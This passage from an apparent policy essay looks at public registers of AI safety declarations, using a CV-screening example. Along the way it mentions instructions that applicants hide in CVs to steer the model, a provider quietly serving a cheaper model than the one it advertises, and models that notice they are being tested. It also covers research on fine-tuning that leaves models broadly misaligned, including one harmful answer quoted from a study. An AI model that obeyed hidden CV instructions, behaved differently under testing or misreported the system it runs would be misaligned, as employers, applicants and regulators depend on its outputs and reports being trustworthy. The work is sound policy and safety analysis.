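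The statement describes the company rather than its model. The developer gives its trading names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for questions from government. A privately held developer also lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%, so a company with no majority shareholder would have no owners to list. The office can prescribe further information, which could include safety properties, but nothing in the section requires that. New York deals with safety information through separate duties to publish it.

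A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The section doesn't require the office to verify a statement. After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of penalties would come to $365,000, a small sum for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

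The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law doesn't expressly require it to publish the rest of each statement, so the public may see little more than company names.

### China's algorithm filings

China has required companies to file information about algorithms since March 2022, when its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect. They covered services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as news feeds and short-video apps. A provider had ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposed to make public. It had the same time to report a change.

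The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, or its provincial counterpart then had 30 working days to act. If the documents were complete, it issued a filing number and published the entry. The provider had to display the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 extended the filing duty to chatbots and similar services with this kind of influence, and required a security assessment.

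Chinese users can therefore follow a link from a product to its entry, which the EU database doesn't offer. The self-assessment, the part most like a safety declaration, went to the regulator, while the public saw a text the provider had drafted. Under the 2022 provisions, a provider that obtained its filing with false material could lose it. In serious cases the regulator could also fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

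### How officials fill in the forms

The Canadian and German registers mainly cover the public sector, but researchers have read their entries, which gives some idea of what people write when asked to describe an AI system.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied the register of federal AI systems that Canada released in November 2025. They counted the answers in fields such as status, users and vendor for all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. They then sorted the written descriptions using a framework for studying algorithms in public administration. One researcher did the first round of sorting and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often independent readers would have agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the conclusions about wording.

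About 86% of the systems in Canada's federal register are for government staff. About 44% of all the systems were still in development and 39% were in production. Nearly a quarter of entries don't specify what data the system uses. Most of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies don't appear in the register, though some may have no AI to report.

Some entries describe a system as a pilot or an experiment. Many others describe error-prone work, such as classifying or summarising documents, but mention only speed and convenience. One border agency tool, Fuzzy Search, flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags. Few entries come with a completed algorithmic impact assessment, which federal policy requires for automated decision systems.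 Das and colleagues also cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment. They could not find Chinook, which immigration officials use to process visa applications, at least under that name.

Das and colleagues read only the register, so they can't tell whether officers receive training or written guidance that the entries leave out. They worry that such a register becomes a compliance exercise that makes systems visible without helping anyone contest them. The EU form could easily lead to the same kind of entries. A vendor that has to give a "basic and concise description" of how its product works has good reason to mention the hours it saves recruiters, but isn't prompted to mention the product's errors.

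The German study instead turned the requirements in Lorenz's proposal for a national register into checklists and marked two existing platforms against them. Each item got a "yes", "no" or "partially", or "no access" where an outsider couldn't tell. The first platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), lists AI in the German public administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 working systems, and by May 2026 it had 115 active ones and 205 others at various stages of planning or retirement. The second, Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS), is a showcase for German AI research and business, with 1,305 projects. Filing is voluntary on both platforms.

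MaKI is the more informative case because its fields largely follow Annex VIII, which makes it a rough preview of the EU database. It also has extra fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. PLS has no such fields, and its input form accepts any text. Neither platform lets readers attach comments or corrections to an entry. The researchers couldn't establish whether anyone reviews entries or updates them after a system changes, and they rightly count this as missing access rather than failure. They also warn against reading their charts as scores, because the checklists give a missing logo the same weight as a missing fundamental rights assessment.

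Registering a system can still prompt useful checks. The German study cites research by Nieuwenhuizen in the Netherlands, where more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Registering nonetheless made civil servants ask whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. A vendor that has to upload a signed declaration may similarly discover that it never ran the test the declaration relies on. The effect could be weaker in a company trying to close a sale, and the Dutch research doesn't cover companies.

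### What the employer would find

The EU's recruitment rules should apply by early 2028, and the database should be open if the Commission keeps to its timetable. If the employer looks up the vendor and the developer then, before renewing its licence, it still won't be able to confirm from any of these registers that hidden instructions succeed 0.2% of the time or that the product passes men and women at similar rates.

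The employer may find no EU entry for the CV product. That alone wouldn't show that the vendor had broken the law, since the product may have been on sale before December 2027 without a significant redesign since. The employer would have to ask the vendor for the launch date and the history of changes. If there is an entry, the status field is worth checking first, because it shows whether the vendor has recalled the product or taken it off the market. The next field to check is the intended purpose. If the entry describes a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters to review, and the employer has been rejecting the bottom half automatically, then the employer has been using the tool differently from how the vendor intended. The employer can then check whether the instructions for use contain a figure it could test.

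In New York, the employer could check whether the developer has filed. If the developer is not listed, it might be breaking the law, or it might be too small for the law to apply. A Chinese filing would exist only if the developer or the vendor offered a service in China that could influence public opinion. That might include the developer's public chatbot, but probably not a CV product sold to employers.

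The Canadian and German registers could be more useful than their gaps suggest if a public body uses the same product. Canada's register includes commercial legal research tools such as Lexis+ AI, and the entries describe pilots in which staff compare the AI's output with their usual way of working. A similar entry for the CV product would name a department that had tried it on real work and had no stake in selling it, and the employer could ask that department what it found.

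## How a register of safety declarations could be designed

A register that let the employer check the developer's and the vendor's declarations would need rules on what makers file, when they file it, which parts the public can read and whether the registrar examines an entry before accepting it. It would also need a rule on how courts treat an accepted entry, because that determines how much the employer can recover if the entry is wrong.

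### What makers file, and when

A register can list developers, models, finished systems or single claims. New York's will list developers, so an employer could learn whom to contact but nothing about the product. A register of models suits the hidden-instruction problem better, since one entry from the developer could serve every vendor that builds on Model M. But a vendor can change the model's settings, so the developer's entry may not describe the vendor's product accurately. The EU database lists systems, which are closer to what the employer uses.

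The sample entry for Model M covers a single claim. If a retest refutes it, the registrar can mark that claim withdrawn without changing the developer's other entries. A register with one entry per claim would be large, because a vendor with ten claims and a new version every month would file 120 entries a year. Each claim would also need a link to the system or model it describes, and each system a link to the model inside it. Otherwise the employer couldn't tell which claims apply to its product.

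Any legal definition of AI will leave some software out of the register. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of software that isn't AI under the Act. A vendor that scored CVs with a logistic regression could argue that it didn't have to file a declaration, even if its software rejected the same applicants as an AI system would, for the same bad reasons. Legislators could prevent this by defining what the register covers by use, for example "software that ranks job applicants".

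Companies could be required to file before release, after release, or when they first make a public safety claim. A company that files before release has to commit to a threshold before it sees how the product performs with customers. China's rules allow ten working days after release, so a company can look at early results before it files. If a public claim triggers the duty, the register would also cover small vendors, but a vendor could avoid filing by making no claims. Requiring every vendor of hiring software to answer the same questions would prevent this.

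### Three proposals

Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 that governments register large generative models that exceed a threshold of size and capability set slightly above GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence. They wouldn't hand over the model or the data files, and registering wouldn't require them to run any tests. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, including, at a minimum, removal from the register.

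The strongest part of the 2023 proposal is a ban on using unregistered models, which would apply to developers and to the individuals, companies and government bodies that buy a model's services. Customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration, and developers that didn't register would lose sales. An employer that screens CVs with a vendor's tool would need to know which model the tool uses, so the ban would work only if vendors had to disclose their models.

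The ban would also mean that removing a model from the register penalized people who had done nothing wrong. If the registrar removed Model M because its developer had lied about the training data, the vendor and all its customers would have to stop using the product that day. A registrar might hesitate to remove a model on which thousands of businesses depend, and the developer would know it. A grace period for existing users would make the threat of removal more believable.

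*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, sets out a more detailed version. Developers would register a model before public deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. They could group similar models into families and report only the most capable ones. They would submit details of the model's size, computing power and training data, along with the results of any safety tests they had run, including successful attempts to get past safeguards. They would also state which safety measurements they monitor after release and what level triggers a response.

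McKernon and colleagues don't want the register to require particular tests, because they considered the available ones too immature. That was reasonable in 2024, but it means a developer that had done little testing would have little to report. Most of the filing would stay confidential, and the public could check only whether a developer had registered a given model. Businesses would have to make that check or face fines, much as pharmacies in the United States must confirm that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner.

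*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues, instead proposes a register of AI agents (systems that take actions without a person approving each one) and of the data they use. Each entry would lead to an identified person or company responsible for the agent. The public register would record the agent's identity and changes in its ownership or legal status, while private records would hold the details of what it may do. Companies would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, so registration would become a condition of doing business, as it is for companies, road vehicles and ships on international voyages.

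| | Hadfield and colleagues (2023) | McKernon and colleagues (2024) | *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Large generative models | Frontier models, grouped into families | AI agents and data |
| When to file | Above a size and capability threshold | Before public deployment, above a threshold | Ideally when someone creates the agent |
| What the public sees | Little; filings go to the government | Whether a developer has registered a model | Identity and legal status, searchable by agent and not by name |
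| Required tests | None | None, but developers share the tests they ran | None; software checks the agent's actions against recorded rules |
| Effect of not registering | Unlawful to deploy or use | Fines for developers and business users | Other parties refuse to deal with the agent |

All three would help the employer find out who is responsible for a system, but would be much less help in judging a declaration. The 2024 proposal comes closest to helping with that, since the filing could include the developer's results on hidden instructions, but the employer couldn't read them.

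In the United States, a ban on unregistered models would probably need an act of Congress. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to new models before release. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the order's section on this access explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Blycha and colleagues argue that their register falls outside that clause because it covers agents already in use, which are registered in the name of whoever deploys them.

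### What an entry does in court

At a minimum, an entry gives *notice*, and the employer can use it as evidence if the developer later gives a different account. Notice can also count against the reader. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that in land and company law, what a register discloses largely determines what binds a buyer. If the law treated employers as knowing everything in the AI register, the employer in Berlin couldn't complain that nobody had told it the tests covered only English CVs. That may be fair to a company with a purchasing department, but it would be unfair to the applicant, who had no reason to look.

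A *rebuttable presumption* is stronger, and the important choice is who has to disprove the entry. If the law presumed that the vendor's declared selection rates were correct, a rejected applicant who sued for discrimination would have to disprove them using records that the vendor and the employer hold. Making the declaration would therefore give the vendor an advantage over the applicant.

Legislators could instead let the presumption operate only against the developer. If an independent retest of Model M found seven or more successful attacks in 1,500 doctored CVs, the court would presume the 0.2% declaration false unless the developer explained the result. If the true rate were 0.6%, three times the declared figure, a single retest would trigger the presumption about 79% of the time. A developer whose declaration was accurate would have about a 3% chance of failing one retest, but about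 a 64% chance of failing at least one if 30 customers each ran the test on fresh CVs. The registrar would therefore have to pool the results or require a second test before the presumption applied.

The strongest weight a register entry can carry is a *guarantee with compensation*, as in land registration. Someone who relied on a wrong entry can be compensated without proving that anyone was careless.

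### How land registers guarantee title

Lawyers describe this kind of land register by three principles. Under the *mirror principle*, the register accurately reflects who owns a piece of land and which rights affect it. Under the *curtain principle*, a buyer does not need to investigate anything outside the register, such as old deeds or a private trust under which the owner holds the land. Under the *insurance principle*, the state compensates people who suffer a loss because the register is wrong.

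A land register doesn't show every right that binds a buyer. The rights it leaves out are called *overriding interests*. In England and Wales, a tenant with a lease of seven years or less usually has one, so a buyer has to let the tenant stay. A person who lives in the house and owns a share of it may have one too. The compensation scheme generally doesn't cover the buyer's loss, because the register was never supposed to show these rights. Buyers therefore still visit the property and ask who lives there.

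Some facts and rights would be binding even though the safety register didn't show them, like overriding interests in land registration. One example is a job applicant's right to sue over discrimination. In English law, an occupier's right generally doesn't bind a buyer who didn't know about it if a reasonably careful inspection wouldn't have revealed that the person lived there. Legislators could apply the same reasoning to AI. If an employer made reasonable checks and still couldn't have discovered a weakness, the vendor or developer could bear the cost, at least as between them and the employer. The applicant's claim would have to survive, since the applicant had no chance to inspect anything.

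### Why safety is harder to guarantee than title

A land registry can make someone an owner because ownership is a legal status. If it registers the wrong person and the law protects the entry, that person becomes the owner and the state compensates the one who lost out. A register of AI safety declarations can't change a system's failure rate in this way. If hidden instructions succeed against a system 4% of the time, registering the rate as 0.2% doesn't lower it, whatever the entry's legal force, and the registrar can only compensate people for the consequences.

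Those consequences also arrive differently, because errors in a land register mostly affect one property at a time. If a register holds 10,000 titles, each with a 0.1% chance per year of an error that costs €100,000, the registrar can expect about ten claims a year, or €1 million. The chance of more than 20 claims in a year is around 0.2%, so a €2 million reserve built up from fees will nearly always cover a year's claims.

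A safety register might cover ten models, each used by 1,000 employers. If each model had a 0.1% chance per year of its declaration turning out false, and a false declaration cost each employer €100,000, the average cost would again be €1 million a year. But in about 99 years out of 100 nobody would claim anything, and in the remaining year the registrar would owe at least €100 million. The €2 million reserve would cover at most 2% of that. Private insurance may not cover the rest, since Anthropic has told investors that it might be unable to insure against the damages from a catastrophic incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

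A cap on payouts would keep the scheme solvent, but it would also reduce the amount promised to users. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes a register of AI agents with several tiers. The top tier requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum. If the bond behind Model M were €1 million and 1,000 employers claimed on it, each would receive €1,000.

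The curtain principle also transfers badly. A house buyer loses little by skipping the old deeds, because the registry has already settled who owns the house. But an employer that skipped its own checks would miss things no register could show, such as how the product treats that employer's applicants.

A registrar could still guarantee the facts it controls: which company filed an entry, when, and whether anyone has altered the text since. If its website showed the wrong version of a declaration or left out a withdrawal notice, and the employer lost money, the registrar would have caused the loss and could reasonably pay for it. These errors would also tend to be independent of one another, like errors in a land register. If the declaration itself were false, the company that made it would have to pay.

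### Making the company that files liable

Securities law takes that approach. A US company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. The SEC doesn't guarantee the contents. If the statement includes a materially false claim, or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from misleading readers, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. They generally don't have to prove that the company was careless, or even that they read the statement. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a strong reason to check the company's claims before anyone buys.

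The SEC reviews filings without judging whether the shares are a good investment. Its staff may ask a company to substantiate business claims or say more about risks, and companies often revise the text in response. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* compares successive drafts of one filing. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June 2026, amended it five times and published it on 26 October. The table of contractual obligations was blank in all versions up to then, but a week later it showed a total of $895.4 billion. Outsiders can see that the text changed, but they usually can't tell which changes the SEC asked for. An AI register that kept old versions would let the vendor see, for example, that a developer had raised its declared failure rate.

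The same filing includes a statement about safety. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research enough to double the pace of capability improvements. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold in an amended filing. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in the amendment, dated 2 November, Anthropic also stressed that it had not found any current model to exceed the threshold and admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice past accelerations.

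Three days later, the research organisation METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

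On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a vendor that read only the system card would have missed the company's more serious conclusion.

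The legal weight of that conclusion depends on who relies on it. Up to 20% of the shares were set aside for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). These investors can sue if the statement turns out to be materially false and their shares lose value. A vendor that chose Claude for its CV product because of something in the filing has no such claim, unless it also bought shares. The law compensates shareholders only for a fall in the share price. An investor who paid the offer price of $83 had nothing to claim after the first day of trading, when the shares rose by more than 34%, whatever the company's models might do later.

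Liability also makes companies hedge. Anthropic told investors that it tries to mitigate catastrophic risks but "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and played down the danger. The company made its firmest promise outside the filing, after its shares had begun trading. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

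An AI register with similar liability would attract the same cautious language if developers could write what they liked. Fixed fields would limit this, because a developer can surround "no more than 0.2%" with warnings but can't easily make the number vague. It could still declare a higher figure, such as 2%, to protect itself, but the vendor would at least know what figure the developer was willing to be held liable for.

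A register should keep the hedges that are informative. Anthropic warned that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning, that new capabilities may be discovered only after a model is in use. The register should show such warnings next to a clean test result, so that an employer doesn't have to search for them in 94 pages of risk factors.

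### Secrecy and security

Developers object that a register would expose trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues take this seriously, because details such as model size, algorithms and training data could help competitors and encourage a race in which developers cut corners on safety. They propose keeping nearly everything confidential. Other registers divide information more evenly between public and confidential. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, the public can see how a substance is classified and labelled, while its full composition and manufacturing process stay private.

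A safety register could divide its fields in a similar way. The nine fields in the sample entry for Model M don't reveal how the developer built the model, and the employer needs all of them, including the threshold, the test population and the identity of the tester. But the 1,500 hidden instructions should stay confidential, because applicants could copy any that worked, and the developer could train the next model to resist exactly those, which would ruin the test. The registrar could hold the instructions and release them to a laboratory hired for a retest.

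The secret part of a declaration is sometimes the most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported that some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about Anthropic's risk were redacted. The public could read METR's conclusions but had to trust it for some of the evidence. In a register, such an entry might still deserve some legal weight if an independent examiner had seen the evidence, but the entry should state that readers cannot check the evidence themselves.

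Even truthful safety data can also help an attacker. Suppose the entry for Model M broke the failure rate down by method, with 0.1% for instructions hidden in white text and 3% for those hidden in a file's metadata. The breakdown would be useful to employers, but it would also show applicants where to hide an instruction. The registrar could publish only the overall rate and give the breakdown to vendors, who can fix the weakness. McKernon and colleagues also list the location of computing hardware and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities as information that could help criminals.

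A central store of such material would be a target for attackers, and the simplest protection is to collect less. In the CV example, the registrar doesn't need to know where the developer's data centres are. If an accredited laboratory kept the test files, a break-in at the register would expose mostly public information.

### The cost of examination and the risk of false assurance

Examining a declaration takes far more work than filing one. Retesting one claim about Model M means running 1,500 CVs three times with the hidden instruction and, say, three times without it. At one cent a run, those 9,000 runs cost €90. The examiner's time is the larger expense. If an examiner needs two days to judge whether the test population and the metric are reasonable, a vendor with 120 new entries a year would take up 240 working days, more than a year's work for one person. A registrar with 1,000 such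 vendors could never examine every entry.

The registrar could check a random sample of entries without warning. If it checked 5%, a vendor that filed 120 entries a year would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one checked. If a tenth of those 120 entries were false, the registrar would have about a 46% chance of checking at least one false entry. To deter false filing, the penalty for a false entry would therefore need to be at least about twice what a vendor gains by filing false ones. The registrar could also look more closely at entries that many products depend on, since one check of Model M would benefit all 1,000 employers.

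The examiners need to be independent of the companies that file entries. McKernon and colleagues prefer a government agency. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as warnings about outsourcing. *Law at the Speed of AI* allows for an accredited private registrar if the registrar is independent of every AI operator and owes its duties to a court or regulator. A government agency is less likely to depend on developers for income, but it may struggle to hire people who can judge the tests.

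The objection about false assurance is harder to answer, because people already mistake registration for approval, as the misleading FDA certificates showed. McKernon and colleagues worry about "safety-washing", in which the public trusts a model because of weak tests, yet they also want registered models to carry an official logo. Under their proposal, a model could get the logo without passing any test, so the CV vendor could display it beside an unexamined claim about fair selection. US securities law bars companies from suggesting that registration means the SEC has approved their shares or found the filing accurate, and an AI register would need the same rule. The register could also replace the logo with a sentence that vendors must reproduce in full, such as "The developer filed this claim on 16 November 2026. The registrar has not tested it."

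Such labels help only if the entries behind them are honest and current. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of the Chinese and UK registers, concludes that oversight depends on mandatory registration, verification and consequences. It cites a House of Lords report that called for regular review of the UK register's entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones. Even entries with little detail can be useful in bulk. Researchers can learn a good deal about the structure of China's AI industry by combining its filings. If vendors had to name the model they used, a regulator could use a similar collection to find every hiring product built on Model M after someone discovers a fault in it.

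## Tying an entry to the system in use and keeping it current

A regulator could use a register to trace a fault only if the entries still described the products on sale. The sample entry for Model M covers the release of 3 November 2026, with its reasoning mode and document filter turned on and no outside tools. The developer, the vendor and the employer can each change the system after that date without anyone updating the entry.

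### How an entry comes to describe the wrong system

The vendor's software sends each CV to the developer's servers, where Model M runs, and gets a score back, so the developer can replace the model behind the same name without the vendor doing anything. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out that a provider may also gain by advertising a better model than the one it serves, because better models tend to cost more to run.

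A vendor can change how a product behaves without changing the model, for instance by rewriting the prompt or switching the reasoning mode. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with reasoning off and then on, without changing the weights of any model. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for the three smaller models. A vendor that turns reasoning off to save money might therefore improve its product on this measure but make it worse at resisting hidden instructions, and nobody would know without a test.

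The vendor, or an employer with its own technical staff, can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on extra examples. Many developers offer this as a service. The CV vendor might fine-tune its model on 10,000 old applications and the recruiters' decisions on them, with nothing harmful in the data.

### What fine-tuning does to safety training

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, none about safety. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training, and then put 440 unsafe requests to each model. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two models that differed only in their seed fulfilled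 73% and 82% of the requests. So if the vendor retrains on the same data with the same settings, its test of the previous copy doesn't cover the new one.

When the researchers trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, most of the damage disappeared. The damage seems to come more from new content than from the retraining itself.

A year later, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Canada's National Research Council, found a less uniform effect. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Only the smallest model got worse on average. Two larger ones ended about where they had started, and one with a poor initial record improved. Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models that had learned to answer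 with a single letter did so even when asked for something dangerous, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An automatic judge could mislabel the output of a CV product that gives only a score in the same way.

Results for public fine-tunes are also mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports that eight models related to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than that model. But the largest drop, 17.5 points, came from the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points. The sample also included models that people had deliberately made unsafe. A similar group built on Qwen showed no average loss of safety.

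Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also cause harmful behavior on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and call it *emergent misalignment* in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. One answer suggested that a user tired of their husband hire a hitman. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model picks up the apparent intent behind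 the answers as well as their content.

The effect is less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping the training early would help, because in their tests misalignment and coding skill did not develop at the same pace. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven affected runs, they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the new skill. A vendor could use that method only if it tested for misalignment at several points during training.

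Repairs need testing as well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers report that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar recovery after only 40 examples, but the safe examples were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

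For the CV vendor, the most relevant follow-up is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including discrimination. They express each change as a fraction of the room left for the model to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

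Here $r$ is the rate of bad answers. After training on insecure code, the models scored zero on the eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, yet $\Delta$ for discrimination was 0.18. A model that had given discriminatory answers 10% of the time would then give them about 26% of the time. The average $\Delta$ across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, though the study trained each model only once per dataset. A vendor that fine-tunes Model M therefore has to measure its selection rates again, because it can't infer them from the developer's entry or from a good overall safety score.

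### Hashes, signatures, attestations and proofs

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the entry for Model M lists the hash of its weights, anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the registered version. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second can hash a model with 70 billion two-byte weights (140 gigabytes) in a little over two minutes.

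However, the vendor and the employer have no copy of the weights to hash. Latif and colleagues found that switching the reasoning mode changed the unsafe-answer rate by up to 9.1 points, but the switch leaves the hash the same. The entry should therefore list a second hash, calculated from a file with the settings, system prompt, filters and list of tools. A hash also doesn't show how much has changed. A developer that compresses the weights to make the model run faster gets a new hash whether or not the model's behaviour shifts.

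A *digital signature* connects the hash to a company. The developer signs the entry with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved this exact text and that nobody has altered it since. Signing costs very little, but a developer can also sign a false declaration. The signature on November's entry will also still be valid in January, after the developer has moved its customers to another model. The signed text therefore needs a date, and the registrar needs a list of cancelled keys in case someone steals a key.

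Neither method shows which model is running on the developer's servers, but *hardware attestation* can. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't easily read or change what runs inside. The chip records hashes of the software loaded there and signs the record with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such records to back up the claims on a model's documentation card. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a version close to a safety register. The auditor and the developer load the model, the test code and the test data into the sealed environment, without having to reveal their secrets to each other, then run the test and publish the signed result in a public registry.

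Running the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as using ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as using the graphics chips that usually run large models. The overhead can be much lower, since *Atlas* (2025) cites under 10% for running Llama 2 in Intel's sealed environments. The employer would need two attestations with matching hashes, one from the test and one from the server that scores its CVs. Even then, it would have to trust the chip's maker, and it would learn nothing about how the system handles inputs outside the test.

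A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a calculation with its secret weights gave a certain result, without revealing the weights. It relies on mathematics, so users don't have to trust a chip. In the method of South and colleagues, the developer first turns the model into a fixed list of arithmetic steps, which produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer then runs the model on the test set and, for each input, proves that a model whose weights have a certain hash gave the output. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. With a further proof, the developer can publish the score and keep the individual outputs private.

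A proof takes much longer to make than to check. In 2024, one proof for a language model with just 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds to make and 2.7 seconds to check. Proving has since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares recent systems and finds that they take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) to make a proof. At those speeds, proving the 9,000 runs in a retest of Model M, at 1,000 tokens each, would take between 50 hours and 94 days on the equipment used for those systems, and longer for a larger model. The developer could shorten this by using more machines.

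Some of the speedup comes from proving less. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than an earlier system, zkLLM, partly because of newer hardware, but it doesn't yet keep the weights secret. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, but it assumes that models which behave differently also differ measurably inside. Proofs can also cover fine-tuning. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), they took two to four minutes to make and under four seconds to check. A vendor could use one to show that it had trained on the data it registered, but not that the resulting model was safe.

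A proof of a test score doesn't show that the developer uses the same model for its customers. South and colleagues suggest that customers check this by challenging the developer. The employer picks a CV that the product has already scored, and the developer must prove that the registered model gives that CV the same score. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of CVs, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The checker also has to tell a swapped model from ordinary variation between runs, which is the problem that *DiFR* (2025) addresses. The proof still wouldn't cover the vendor's document filter and prompt unless the vendor included them. South and colleagues also acknowledge that the usefulness of a verified test result depends on how good the test is.

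A register could reasonably require hashes and signatures from everyone now, since they take little effort. Attestation makes most sense for hosted models that many products depend on. Proofs are worth the effort mainly when a developer won't let an outside laboratory handle its weights, even in a sealed environment.

### When a change counts as substantial in EU law

These methods can show that a system has changed, but whether the change matters is also a legal question. Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. The provider then has to assess the system again. An employer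 that makes such a change itself can take on a provider's duties.

| Vendor's change | In the first assessment? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
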